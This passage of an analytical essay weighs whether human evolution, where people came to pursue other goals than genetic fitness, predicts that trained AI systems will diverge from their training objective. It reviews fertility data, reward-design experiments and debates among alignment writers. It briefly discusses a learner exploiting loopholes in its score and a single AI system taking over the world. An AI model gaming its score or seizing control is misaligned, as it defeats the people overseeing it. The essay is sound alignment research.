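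Cannell replies that humans are a success by any reasonable definition, and that selection also acts between species, which protects against genes that ruin their hosts. TekhneMakre answers that nearly all the selection that shaped humans happened within the species. This matters more for the inner argument, which is about where people's motives came from. Cannell could still be right that humans are doing extremely well by a measure that selection within the species didn't track.

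He also argues that individual failures to reproduce are irrelevant. In many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection couldn't work if everyone reproduced equally well. He compares this to companies, which mostly pursue profit even though much of their innovation comes from internal competition. TekhneMakre thinks the important question is whether a person who failed to reproduce would obviously have succeeded by trying. An animal that dies young and a healthy adult who decides against children both leave no offspring, but only the adult's decision is evidence about motives.

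A large population doesn't show that people want to spread their genes, because farming and medicine keep children alive whether or not their parents care about that. TekhneMakre therefore calls today's large population a temporary side effect of humanity's power. Cannell objects that "temporary" assumes the outcome in dispute. He is right that a forecast isn't evidence, but we already have evidence of what people do when technology gives them more control over reproduction.

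### Asking people what they want

Soares uses imaginary offers to test whether people care only about genetic fitness. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food, and to compensate you for any loss of attractiveness to partners. A person who cared only about fitness would accept. In a harsher version, you die now, and something made from your atoms spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Soares expects most people to find this abhorrent. He also asks whether parents would think they had lost almost everything of value if their children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes.

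People might refuse such offers only because they distrust strange offers. But sperm donation is a real opportunity, and TekhneMakre points out that few men are very interested in it. Cannell replies that some men go to great lengths to donate, even committing serious crimes. He also mentions Elon Musk as someone on track to leave many descendants without consciously aiming to. TekhneMakre accepts the most determined donors as examples but not Musk, because he could have far more children by donating sperm.

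Soares raises the objection to his own case that if a small change in human psychology could greatly increase fitness, natural selection would probably have produced it already. That is a good argument about the ancestral environment, which had no sperm banks. But a man today who wanted descendants as much as most people want money could use one to have many more than his neighbours.

Most people still have children or want them, according to a 2022 study that Sotala cites. It found that 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted them. Sotala also argues that a desire for sex could never have been enough to produce surviving offspring, because babies need years of care. People also needed a desire to have children and a desire to look after them, and they still have both desires. He therefore rejects the simple story in which evolution gave people a sex drive and contraception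 then broke its link with reproduction.

Soares agrees that people love their children, but he claims that they love the children themselves, not the copies of genes inside them. In ordinary life the two occur together, so he needs such strange examples to separate them.

### What people do with more options

Food is the usual example of new technology exposing an old motive. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* explains that the human sense of taste suited people who were close to starvation and ate foods like apples and roast rabbit, but now operates among cheap chocolate and constant advertising. Yudkowsky and Soares add the example of artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the taste for sugar without providing the energy that made the taste useful.

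*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by a social scientist, objects that the sweetener example supports the opposite conclusion. Calories helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but in a rich country with plenty of food, eating too much sugar leads to obesity, which harms health and fertility. A sweetener could therefore bring people's behaviour closer to what fitness requires. The reviewer adds that nobody is starving or failing to reproduce because they eat too much Splenda.

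This objection is mostly right about fitness. Sweetness went along with energy, and energy went along with having descendants. Sweetness without energy is harmful only while food is scarce. But people drink diet soda because it tastes good and they want to stay slim, and hardly anyone drinks it to have more descendants. So sweeteners illustrate how a motive can persist without the effect that made it useful, but they are poor evidence that people are losing fitness.

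Contraception directly affects the number of descendants, so it makes a better test. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world's fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. This rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and gave birth at the rates of a single year. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to hold steady where few children die, and somewhat more where child mortality is higher. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026), which draws on UN data, reports that 131 of 237 countries and areas, home to 68 per cent of the world's people, are below 2.1.

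In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that global fertility had probably fallen below the replacement rate for the first time. According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026), they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The Russian outlet АПН's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026) reports that they found fertility falling in 219 countries, with no sign of stabilisation in any. It gives Singapore's 2025 fertility rate as 0.87. If that rate lasted and nobody moved in or out, each generation would be about two fifths the size of the one before.

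The world's population is still growing because earlier generations had larger families, so many people are now of childbearing age. Cannell's measure can therefore keep rising for decades after the average couple stops replacing itself.

But people limited family size long before the pill. Cannell says that forms of condom go back at least 5,000 years. Sotala quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about one fifth of their children. The book also reports that 54 of 141 births in a study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Foragers find it hard to carry more than one small child from camp to camp, while farmers can put children to work and tend to have more of them. Sotala suggests that people have always adjusted family size to their circumstances, and that modern people are doing the same in a society more like that of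 foragers.

A forager who raises fewer children may end up with more surviving descendants, because each child gets more food and care. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) used church records from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland and reported evidence of a trade-off between the number of children and each child's chances of reproducing. If having fewer children still leads to more descendants, low birth rates could be good for fitness.

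### Do small families pay off later?

Some researchers have proposed that having fewer children might eventually lead to more descendants, if the advantages those children receive last. A couple with two children can give each of them a better education and a larger inheritance than a couple with six can. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed instead that people evolved to seek wealth and status because these used to help their children survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on their children's prospects, even though nearly all children survive without that spending.

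Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested these ideas in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, along with all their registered descendants up to 2009. To estimate each person's long-term fitness, they multiplied the number of further children each living descendant could expect to have by that descendant's relatedness to the original person, then added up the results. A grandchild's expected children count for a quarter, for example, and a great-grandchild's for an eighth.

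Small families did bring social success. People with few siblings got better school marks, were more likely to go to university and earned more than people from large families. Their grandchildren still had most of these advantages, though in weaker form. A small family helped most when the parents already had high status.

The social advantages didn't lead to more descendants. Smaller families didn't improve the survival, marriage or fertility of later generations. The more children people in the study had, the more grandchildren and great-grandchildren they had, with no sign of levelling off even in the largest families. The number of children that would have maximised long-term fitness was far above the average of 1.7. People from families of seven or more had slightly higher estimated fitness than people from families of one or two.

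The study can't show what would have happened if others had had more children, because people who had many may have been the ones best placed to raise them. It also covers one generation in one country with a strong welfare state. But Goodman and colleagues found the same straight-line pattern among people from richer and poorer families, and earlier studies over shorter periods had consistent results. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016), a review of the field, found no evidence that low-fertility families ever make up for having fewer children by having more descendants later. Even in theoretical models, researchers have found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which such families outlast those that have more children earlier.

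These results are compatible with what Sotala and Soares each say about motives, so they don't decide between them. Parents may weigh children against status and comfort much as their ancestors did, but in Sweden this no longer leads them to have anywhere near the number of children that would maximise fitness.

### Selection on family size today

Natural selection continues if people differ in how many children they have and the differences are partly heritable. Goodman and colleagues report that having a first child earlier is one of the traits that studies most consistently find under selection, in both sexes and in traditional and modern populations. They also cite a study of American women that found selection for shorter height, lower cholesterol and lower blood pressure. The pattern for other traits varies by country. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*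 cites a review that found lower fertility among people with higher cognitive test scores in modern Western societies, but also a Swedish study that found the opposite among men.

Selection could in principle reverse the fall in birth rates. Suppose that 5 per cent of people come from families that average 2.4 children and everyone else comes from families that average 1.4. If people always had as many children as their parents did, people from the larger families would make up half the population after five or six generations. The average would rise above 2.1 after about seven generations, or roughly two centuries.

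Real children often choose differently from their parents, which would slow this down a lot. Colleran describes models in which new ways of life that favour small families spread faster than natural selection can respond to them. The present fall in fertility may not be permanent, but selection could take a very long time to reverse it, and the conditions behind that selection might have changed again by then.

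### How close a match is close enough?

The human record supports the second premise of the inner argument if we judge by what individuals want. It also gives some support to the fifth, since people have used new options to pursue other things at the expense of having descendants. But the average woman still has about two children, and the species isn't close to extinction.

Soares argues that this partial match is less reassuring than it looks. He thinks the future would not be particularly good if an AI system cared about human welfare only in the way that people care about fitness, because two goals that mostly agree in familiar conditions can require very different actions when someone pursues one of them to an extreme. For example, people who could live in computers might keep their families and love them as much as before, but give up DNA altogether, which would reduce their genetic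 fitness to zero.

Sotala draws a different lesson. People sometimes choose other things over children because selection favoured many desires, and those desires compete. Developers could train a system towards human values alone, so it might have fewer competing motives. That depends on whether training can produce a system with so few motives. We can't learn this from humans, because natural selection didn't select for having so few.

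Cannell expects power to be spread over many AI systems, whose individual departures from human values would partly cancel out, as those of individual people do in a large population. This helps only if the systems don't all depart in the same direction, and people almost everywhere have done so at once by having fewer children. He accepts that his comparison fails if a single system suddenly takes over the world. He likens that to one medieval person gaining control of everything by magic, and gives a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by the standard of genetic fitness.

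## Why do animals have drives rather than a wish for fitness?

An animal that wanted only to spread its genes could in principle eat, mate and flee predators whenever doing so would lead to more descendants. Real animals do these things because they are hungry, lustful or afraid. In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people value anything except successful descendants, if those are all that count in evolution.

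There are at least four possible reasons. Evidence of fitness may arrive too late and too rarely for an animal to learn from it. Ancestral brains may have had no concept of fitness, and so could not want it. The genome may be too small to hold the knowledge that such a wish would require. And an animal with limited abilities may leave more descendants if it wants other things. These reasons lead to different predictions about other minds, so the inner argument depends on which of them are right.

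### Fitness comes too late

A rat that falls ill after eating something can learn to avoid that food. It can't learn from its number of grandchildren, because it will probably die before they are all born, and many invertebrates die before they see any offspring. Feedback on reproduction is also rare. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter between humans has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a successful birth.

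The economist Arthur Robson argued in 2001 that an animal which valued only descendants would have too small a sample to learn from, and that valuing more immediate things, such as certain nutrients, eases the problem. If a food raised a baby's chance of survival from 50 to 55 per cent, a mother comparing her own births would need about 540 with the food and 540 without it to have a 95 per cent chance of picking the better diet. Selection can make use of such a small difference because it acts on all the births in a population, over many generations.

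However, drives have to cover everything that matters for fitness. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008), simulated agents chose when to mate and learned from rewards based on energy. They began to mate less, presumably because mating brought them no energy. The researchers solved the problem by adding a reward for mating itself, which they compare to an orgasm.

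### No concept to want

A brain can only want what it can represent. No animal had a concept of genes until biologists developed one little more than a century ago. That is about five human generations, far too few for selection to have spread a new motive that refers to genes. Soares is right that people now understand fitness without caring about it, but they came to understand it long after selection had shaped their motives. Their indifference is therefore weak evidence about a mind that understands its selection criterion while selection is still changing that mind.

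This can't be the whole explanation, because our ancestors did have concepts of children and grandchildren. A wish for as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have been close to a wish for fitness. But people learn such concepts after birth, and DNA can't specify which neurons will come to represent "grandchild" in a particular brain. Selection can more easily build in a reaction to something with simple features. Mice, for example, instinctively flee from a dark shape that grows larger overhead, as an approaching hawk does. Parental love attaches to particular children, but it seems to rely on cues such as having cared for a baby, which would explain why people also love children they adopt.

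### A small genome

The human genome holds about six billion bits, two for each base. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes about 36 bits, so a full list of connections would take about three quadrillion bits, or 500,000 times what the genome can hold.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). The genome can carry only compact rules for wiring a brain, but those rules are enough for many animals to do complicated things soon after birth. Zador and colleagues later tested the idea by compressing the connections of several standard artificial networks into descriptions several orders of magnitude smaller. Networks rebuilt from these descriptions sometimes performed nearly as well before training as the trained originals.

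The bottleneck explains only indirectly why animals lack a wish for fitness. The instruction "have many descendants" is short and would take up less room than a long list of drives, but the knowledge an animal would need to carry it out wouldn't fit. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of carrots. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection favours the ones whose taste leads to the most descendants, however complicated the reasons. An animal that ate carrots only for the sake of its descendants would have to know about vitamin A and its effects on the body. Samuelson and Swinkels say a summary of what people know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages and would probably still be less useful than our tastes.

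### The optimal reward problem

Even an animal that could want fitness might leave more descendants by wanting something else. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a talk at Simon Fraser University, points out that selection and the individual have different information. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good, while the individual knows where the food is today. An animal born liking food can use both pieces of information.

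Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a problem that a computer can solve. It has three main parts:

- A fitness function, F, gives a score to a learner's whole life.
- A reward function, r, determines what the learner finds rewarding while it is alive.
- A distribution of environments, P, gives the probability of being born into each possible world.

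The best reward function to build in is

r* = argmax E[F(h)]

where h is the life of a learner that has reward function r in a world M drawn from P, E is the average over such lives, and argmax picks the r that makes this average largest. This is a case of two-level optimisation. One of the available reward functions simply pays out fitness as the learner earns it. The best reward function therefore can't do worse than that one, but it might do better.

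In one experiment, the learner lives on a six-by-six grid with walls that divide it into four rooms. Food stays in one corner and water in another, but the corners vary from world to world. Eating removes hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness directly, but the learner can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step.

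The learner uses a method called Q-learning. For every state s (its position, hunger and thirst) and every action a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward to come. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

r is the reward it has just received, s′ is its new state, and the maximum is over the actions b it could take next. α is the learning rate, and γ is 0.99, which makes later rewards count slightly less.

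Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave these rewards at each step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The learner is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. It shows a penalty of 0.04 per step for thirst, although the fitness function doesn't count thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst in hungry learners. When the penalty was too large, learners kept drinking and didn't eat often enough.

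The penalty probably helps by making learning faster. If only food is rewarded, the learner assigns no value to drinking until its estimates have risen step by step along the route from the food back to the water. With the penalty, drinking increases the reward immediately. A learner rewarded only for fitness might eventually find the best route, but the fitness function scores its whole life, including the slow start.

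In another experiment, food came in boxes that stayed empty for the first half of each learner's life. The best reward function made hunger less unpleasant beside a box that was just opening than elsewhere. Learners with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and when food appeared, they ate at nearly their full rate from the start. The early behaviour looks like play, and it suggests why selection might favour young animals that enjoy handling things of no immediate use.

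### When wanting the criterion does worse than chance

The most striking result comes from a later paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues). A learner searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it can't detect until it is on the same square. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The learner plans ahead using a model of what usually happens on each square, but the model has no record of which corridors it has just searched. These are the average numbers of worms eaten in 10,000 steps:

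| What the learner finds rewarding | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating worms | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly actions it hasn't taken recently, plus eating worms | 408.7 |

The learner rewarded for exactly what the researchers were measuring did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted worms where it had found them before, so it got stuck there. The best learner had an equally bad model, but a strong reward for novelty kept it moving.

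These worlds are tiny, and the researchers chose a learner whose model didn't suit the task, so the size of the gap isn't an estimate of how much drives help real animals. The experiment does show that an outer process which selects purely on fitness can favour a learner that mainly pursues something else, even when the learner could be given a direct desire for fitness without any penalty.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, then tested what happens as the learner becomes more capable. They let it see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, it moved at random whatever its reward. With a few steps of planning, rewarding novelty helped a lot, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. Once it could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere, rewarding it only for eating worked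 perfectly, so no other reward could do better. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, a learner without limits would gain nothing from a separate reward.

They also tested a world with a dark room in the middle, where the learner couldn't tell exactly where it was. The best reward penalised places where the learner's predictions kept failing, and the learner came to avoid the room by walking around it, much as an animal that fears the dark might. They then gave the same reward to a learner in a world that had a powerful fan instead of a dark room. That learner ate 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 for a learner given the best reward for that world and 0.034 for one rewarded only for eating. A proxy can therefore keep working after a distribution shift if the new setting is difficult in a similar way.

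### How much pleasure to build in

Samuelson and Swinkels prove something similar with a simple model. An animal can accept an option, such as a meal in a dangerous place, or reject it. Let Δ be the true change in its chance of reproducing if it accepts, and let δ be its own estimate of that change. Reproducing is worth 1 to the animal, and selection can also attach a pleasure y to the meal itself. The animal accepts whenever

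y + δ > 0

but for its fitness it should accept whenever Δ > 0. If its estimates are always right, the best value of y is zero, and an animal that cares only about reproducing does strictly better than one that also enjoys the meal. If its estimates are flawed, some other value is almost always better. For example, suppose that when animals think a meal will lower their chances by 5 percentage points, it makes no difference on average. The best y is then 0.05.

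Pleasure only has to make up for what the animal doesn't understand. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship. On this account, drives should become less useful as animals understand more.

The model also gives a reason for temptation. An animal may be good at judging whether today's hunt is too dangerous but bad at judging whether food is plentiful enough to leave a piece of meat uneaten, because that depends on whether a famine could come next year. A strong general liking for meat would make it eat the meat but also take foolish risks when hunting. It does better with a moderate liking for meat and some discomfort at leaving meat that is right in front of it. Some of people's struggle to resist a bowl of nuts would therefore have been useful in the ancestral environment too, so it needn't come only from a mismatch between old motives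 and a new environment.

### Letting the reward evolve

In these experiments, the researchers searched through reward functions themselves. David Ackley and Michael Littman had already let the reward evolve in 1991, in a simulated world of plants, carnivores, trees and walls. Each creature had two small neural networks. The evaluation network, which its genes fixed for life, rated the creature's situation. The action network chose its moves, starting from inherited settings and then learning. If the rating rose after a move, the creature became more likely to repeat that move in similar situations, and if it fell, less likely.

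Ackley and Littman didn't tell their simulated creatures what was good for them. A creature whose evaluation network rated carnivores highly would get better at running towards them, and would leave few offspring. Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both evolution and learning outlived the others, but they didn't publish statistical tests or enough detail for anyone to repeat the experiment exactly.

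Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran each version 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps. Populations with both evolution and learning survived for an average of 1,075 steps, compared with 1,015 for learning alone, 864 for creatures that moved at random and 837 for evolution alone. Adding evolution to learning therefore extended average survival by only about 60 steps. The short runs gave selection little time to improve the evaluation networks, so this isn't a strong test of what evolved drives can do.

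In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) make a different criticism. Ackley and Littman made a good evaluation easy to find by feeding each creature's health and energy, which determined whether it died or reproduced, straight into its evaluation network. Batali and Grundy instead used abstract worlds with 16 states, in which nothing marked the features that mattered. In some of these worlds, the agents evolved motivations that evaluated the effects of their actions fairly accurately. The motivations also contained systematic distortions, which often led to better behaviour, for instance by making important features of the world easier to learn.

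*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes a method, Evolution via Evolutionary Reward, in which the reward matches fitness by construction. It trains agents to help their genes survive and reproduce. Agents cooperate to the degree that they share genes, as inclusive fitness would suggest. In two simple environments, these agents became better at surviving and reproducing than agents produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm.

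Abrantes and colleagues also point out a weakness of evolved drives. When many creatures evolve together, each one's success depends on what the others do, so the best drives keep changing and selection is always catching up. A reward that tracks fitness itself doesn't go out of date, but it has to come from outside the agent, from a program with access to every agent's genes. They describe it as "given by God" and possible only in a simulation. They claim only that this reward always points towards fitness, not that it is the best one to learn from. They compared it with an evolutionary algorithm, so we can't tell from their results whether evolved drives would have done even better.

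### Miller's view of genes and brains

Geoffrey Miller sees drives as the way genes kept brains working for them. He compares genes to future humans and brains to superintelligent AI, because genes are slow and perceive nothing, while the brains they build are fast and capable. He accepts that genes don't literally want anything, but argues that a brain that learns from rewards is risky, because the wrong rewards make it steadily better at doing harmful things.

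Miller argues that animals lack a general wish for fitness because it would depend on cues that are too slow and unreliable, and mutations could easily break it. Other animals could exploit it, and the animal itself could find ways to satisfy it without reproducing. He doesn't think the reason is that animals' brains are too weak, since even a honeybee has about a million neurons. Inbreeding shows why separate drives work better. Its harm appears in the next generation, too late for most animals to learn from, but selection can still build in an aversion to mating with siblings.

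He draws two lessons for AI. One is that developers should distrust any single master goal and treat alignment as several problems. Protecting a system from hackers, getting it to share resources with people and making a household robot safe around children might each need a different solution. The other is that developers should expect failures, because natural selection produced today's drives only after enormous numbers of animals with worse ones had died.

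The first lesson is reasonable where a learner has the limits that made separate drives useful to animals, but Sorg's results suggest that it weakens as those limits disappear. The second is less convincing. Natural selection solves every problem by trial and error, including problems an engineer would find easy, so we can't judge from the number of failures how hard it was to align brains with genes. Miller also counts extinct species as such failures, but a species can have excellent drives and still die out when the climate changes.

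### A learner without these limits

If animals have drives mainly because feedback on fitness comes late, a learner that gets a score after every task should need them less. If the main reason is that animals lack a concept of fitness, the result for a learner should depend on whether it understands its selection criterion while selection is still shaping its motives. If the main reason is the genome's limited size, a process that can write a great deal of knowledge directly into the learner should be freer to give it a general goal.

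Removing one limit may not be enough. The researchers gave the worm-hunting learner the criterion directly, and it got its reward as soon as it ate, but it still needed a taste for novelty because it didn't understand its world. A learner might come to represent the criterion itself and act for its sake if it understood the criterion, got frequent feedback and had room to store both the goal and the knowledge to pursue it. AI training may or may not provide these conditions.

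Even an animal that can plan well ahead may not end up wanting fitness itself. When Sorg's learner could plan eight steps ahead, no reward beat the one for eating, but any other reward that led to the same behaviour would have scored just as well, so selection would not have favoured one over the other. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, wanting only to reproduce is the single best motive because the animal meets some situations in which enjoying the meal leads it to the wrong choice. A learner is therefore more likely to end up wanting the criterion it is selected on if its test environment includes many cases in which following a proxy lowers its score.

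A learner that wants a high score has a reason to look for any loophole in the score, so whether a designer should welcome such a learner depends on how easily the score can be exploited.

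## Is training a neural network enough like evolution for the lesson to carry over?

Most critics of the inner argument accept that people don't care much about genetic fitness. They reject premise 3, the claim that AI training resembles natural selection in the ways that caused this. They think the causes were peculiar to evolution and that developers don't have to reproduce them in training.

### Two levels or one

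The AI researcher Quintin Pope has made this case twice, in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) and *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, make a simpler version of it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent changes every connection in the finished network. They compare natural selection to training a program that then trains a network. Odd habits in a network produced that way would be unsurprising, and would tell us little about networks that developers train directly.

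This is a real difference, but direct control over parameters doesn't give a developer direct control over motives. A maze agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same score in training, even though that training has only one level. Removing evolution's second level therefore removes one source of the gap between motive and criterion but leaves another.

Pope estimates how much faster brains learn than genes evolve. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one small change to the species' genes. In most animals, Pope says, all of that learning is lost when the animal dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture adds the equivalent of roughly 120,000 brain updates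 per generation, so Pope concludes that it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

The calculation treats one generation of selection as worth about one brain update, which is a guess. But even if a generation were worth 1,000 updates, culture would still be more than 100 times as fast.

On Pope's account, this explains why human abilities took off so suddenly. Evolution spent about a billion steps on learning within each lifetime for every step of its own search, and it threw the results away until culture found a way to keep some of them. He sees no comparable waste in AI development. Developers do start each new model from scratch, but he notes that each leading model uses far more computing than the last. If each one uses k times as much as its predecessor, then all the earlier models together used

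1/k + 1/k² + 1/k³ + … = 1/(k − 1)

times as much as the newest. With k = 3 that is one half, so a developer who could somehow reuse every past calculation would gain 50 per cent. The gain would be larger if models stopped growing, but ten equal predecessors would still add only a factor of ten.

Researchers have tried training with two explicit levels, and putting most of the computing into the inner level brought little benefit. Pope cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing on its inner level as on its outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner level and got about the same performance.

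Pope says a developer who wanted to repeat evolution's failure would have to deliberately build an inner learner whose own training signal ignores human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares evolution to a carmaker run by "insane space clowns", whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps, so other carmakers can learn almost nothing from its crash records.

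Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies that these conditions are much stricter than they need to be. An inner learner could arise without anyone intending it, and it would have to be better than the outer process at whatever matters, but not a billion times better. Supervision can also exist and still fail. For example, natural selection still acts on human cultures, and in the past it limited those that discouraged reproduction, such as monastic movements. It does this less well now that cultures change quickly compared with a human lifetime, and many more people live in cultures with very low birth rates.

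The researcher Jan Kulveit disputes Pope's history. Animals had ways of passing on what they learned, including teaching and imitation, long before humans did. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another animal do the same thing. Kulveit takes this as a sign that imitation can pass on a great deal of information. If animals could already learn from each other in these ways, gaining that ability can't fully explain what happened to humans. He suggests that culture was a new kind of evolution, in which ideas began to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out.

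Kulveit illustrates the distinction with a fantasy world in which anyone who exactly repeats a certain 128-bit string can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 per cent. Our ancestors could have been well able to copy each other and still have lacked the string. Once one of them stumbled on it, abilities would have jumped suddenly, even though there was no wasted learning to release.

One reader answered that the older channels are far weaker than speech, and that beaver dams don't get better from one generation to the next. This seems right, and it preserves part of Pope's account, because knowledge that keeps improving as people pass it on may well have been new. But it doesn't explain why that improvement began when it did. Kulveit also points out that what GPT-4 learned in one conversation didn't carry over to the next, which resembles the bottleneck that Pope says AI development lacks.

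### Is weak evidence no evidence?

Pope concludes that anyone who understands why humans turned out as they did, and sees that AI development lacks that cause, should stop citing evolution in forecasts altogether. Mowshowitz argues that if human abilities had grown steadily and most people consciously pursued genetic fitness, people would surely have found that reassuring about AI. The actual outcome must therefore count at least slightly against that reassurance.

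An example with invented numbers shows how both of them can be partly right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that training tends to produce minds that don't care about what it rewarded. If the tendency is real, they think there is a 90 per cent chance that evolution would produce such minds too. If it isn't, they still put the chance at 70 per cent, because of problems specific to evolution. Learning how humans turned out then raises their estimate that the tendency is real from 50 per cent to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.35), or about 56 per cent.

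If Pope's explanation were complete and certain, the two probabilities would be equal and the estimate would stay at 50 per cent. Kulveit objects that nobody understands the origins of culture well enough for that. So the human case is weak evidence, and it will become weaker if historians and biologists confirm that peculiarities of evolution explain the outcome.

### Long chains of reasoning

Pope wrote both essays before developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to write out thousands of reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If developers score only the final answer, an outer process adjusts the model after each batch of attempts, while an inner process explores at length between adjustments. A commenter on Pope's 2023 essay suggested that very long chains on hard problems come close to meeting his three conditions.

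Chains of thought weaken another objection to the analogy. A network passes each fragment of text through a fixed and fairly small number of layers, so a long search can't fit inside a single pass, whereas natural selection can favour a brain that works through millions of steps in a row. A chain of thought lets a model take many steps in a row too, because every fragment it writes becomes input for the next.

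In reply, another participant in that discussion pointed out that training can reach inside the chain. The logarithm of a whole chain's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its fragments, so the basic reinforcement-learning update becomes

θ ← θ + η R Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ)

where aₜ is fragment number t and π(aₜ) is the probability the model gave it after everything before. Every step that came before a good answer becomes more likely. Natural selection can't write a successful hunter's thoughts into the genes of the hunter's children. A model also begins each chain with everything it has already learned, including what human writing taught it about people's values, whereas a newborn has to start learning almost from nothing.

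A reasoning model therefore falls between the two cases. It may get one score for a long stretch of activity, as an animal does, but training also retains the steps it took. This can help or harm. The score R is the same for every step, so the update strengthens a bad habit that happened to precede a right answer as much as the insight that produced the answer. Developers can also score individual steps if they can read them, but they would lose that option if models came to reason in internal numbers instead of words.

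By Pope's count, the second level is still small. He advises developers who fear they have accidentally copied evolution to look for a part of the system that updates about a billion times as often as the outer process. His figure of 1.2 billion brain updates is 12,000 times the length of a chain of 100,000 fragments. The model's parameters also don't change while it is writing.

### Deployed or retrained?

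Pope rejects the usual assumption behind the contraception example, that evolution trained humans in one environment and the modern world then tested them in another. Human brains learn throughout life from rewards and prediction errors, so a child who grows up in a modern city is a fresh training run on new data. Developers who trained the same kind of network twice on different data would expect two different networks, and wouldn't call the difference a failure to generalise.

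Someone who grew up before modern contraception and then adopted it is an already trained system in a new setting. American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960. A woman who was 30 that year and had three children might have read about the pill, understood what it does and asked her doctor for it the same week. Her behaviour would have changed before the pill gave her any experience to learn from. She already wanted sex, rest and a good life for her children, and those wishes would have led to a different choice once the new option existed. She would probably have had fewer descendants as a result.

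Pope could answer that her brain never stopped learning. It did learn a fact about the pill that week, but learning a fact differs from acquiring new motives, and a deployed AI system would also encounter new facts.

Part of his objection still holds. The woman's brain learned from things like pleasure, pain and affection, never from a count of her descendants. Her choice roughly fits what she learned from those rewards and departs only from the criterion that selected her ancestors. Her case shows that motives can produce new behaviour without retraining, but it doesn't show that a system trained directly on some criterion will abandon that criterion when it has more options.

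Mowshowitz thinks Pope's description wouldn't be reassuring even if it were right. If every human is a fresh training run, what a mind ends up wanting depends heavily on the data and conditions of its own run. Developers train each new model on new data and often by new methods, so the last model's good behaviour would be only a limited guide to how the next one will behave. AI systems that keep learning after release would make this worse, because much of their training would come from users and websites that the developer doesn't control.

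### Is a lifetime of learning a better comparison?

If gradient descent resembles learning inside a brain more than it resembles natural selection, people looking for a precedent should study how humans acquire values during their lives. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* adds that this kind of learning is much easier to investigate, because it is happening now and researchers can experiment on it, while nobody can measure the ancestral pressures that shaped our motives.

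Barnett and his co-authors expect the new comparison to give a more hopeful answer. A child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too. "You do get what you train for", they write, reversing Yudkowsky and Soares's slogan. Medieval Europe was close to such a culture. The Church condemned interest for centuries, and many people absorbed the teaching, but merchants disguised interest as a charge for exchanging currencies. A moral upbringing may predict what people say is wrong better than what they do when money is at stake.

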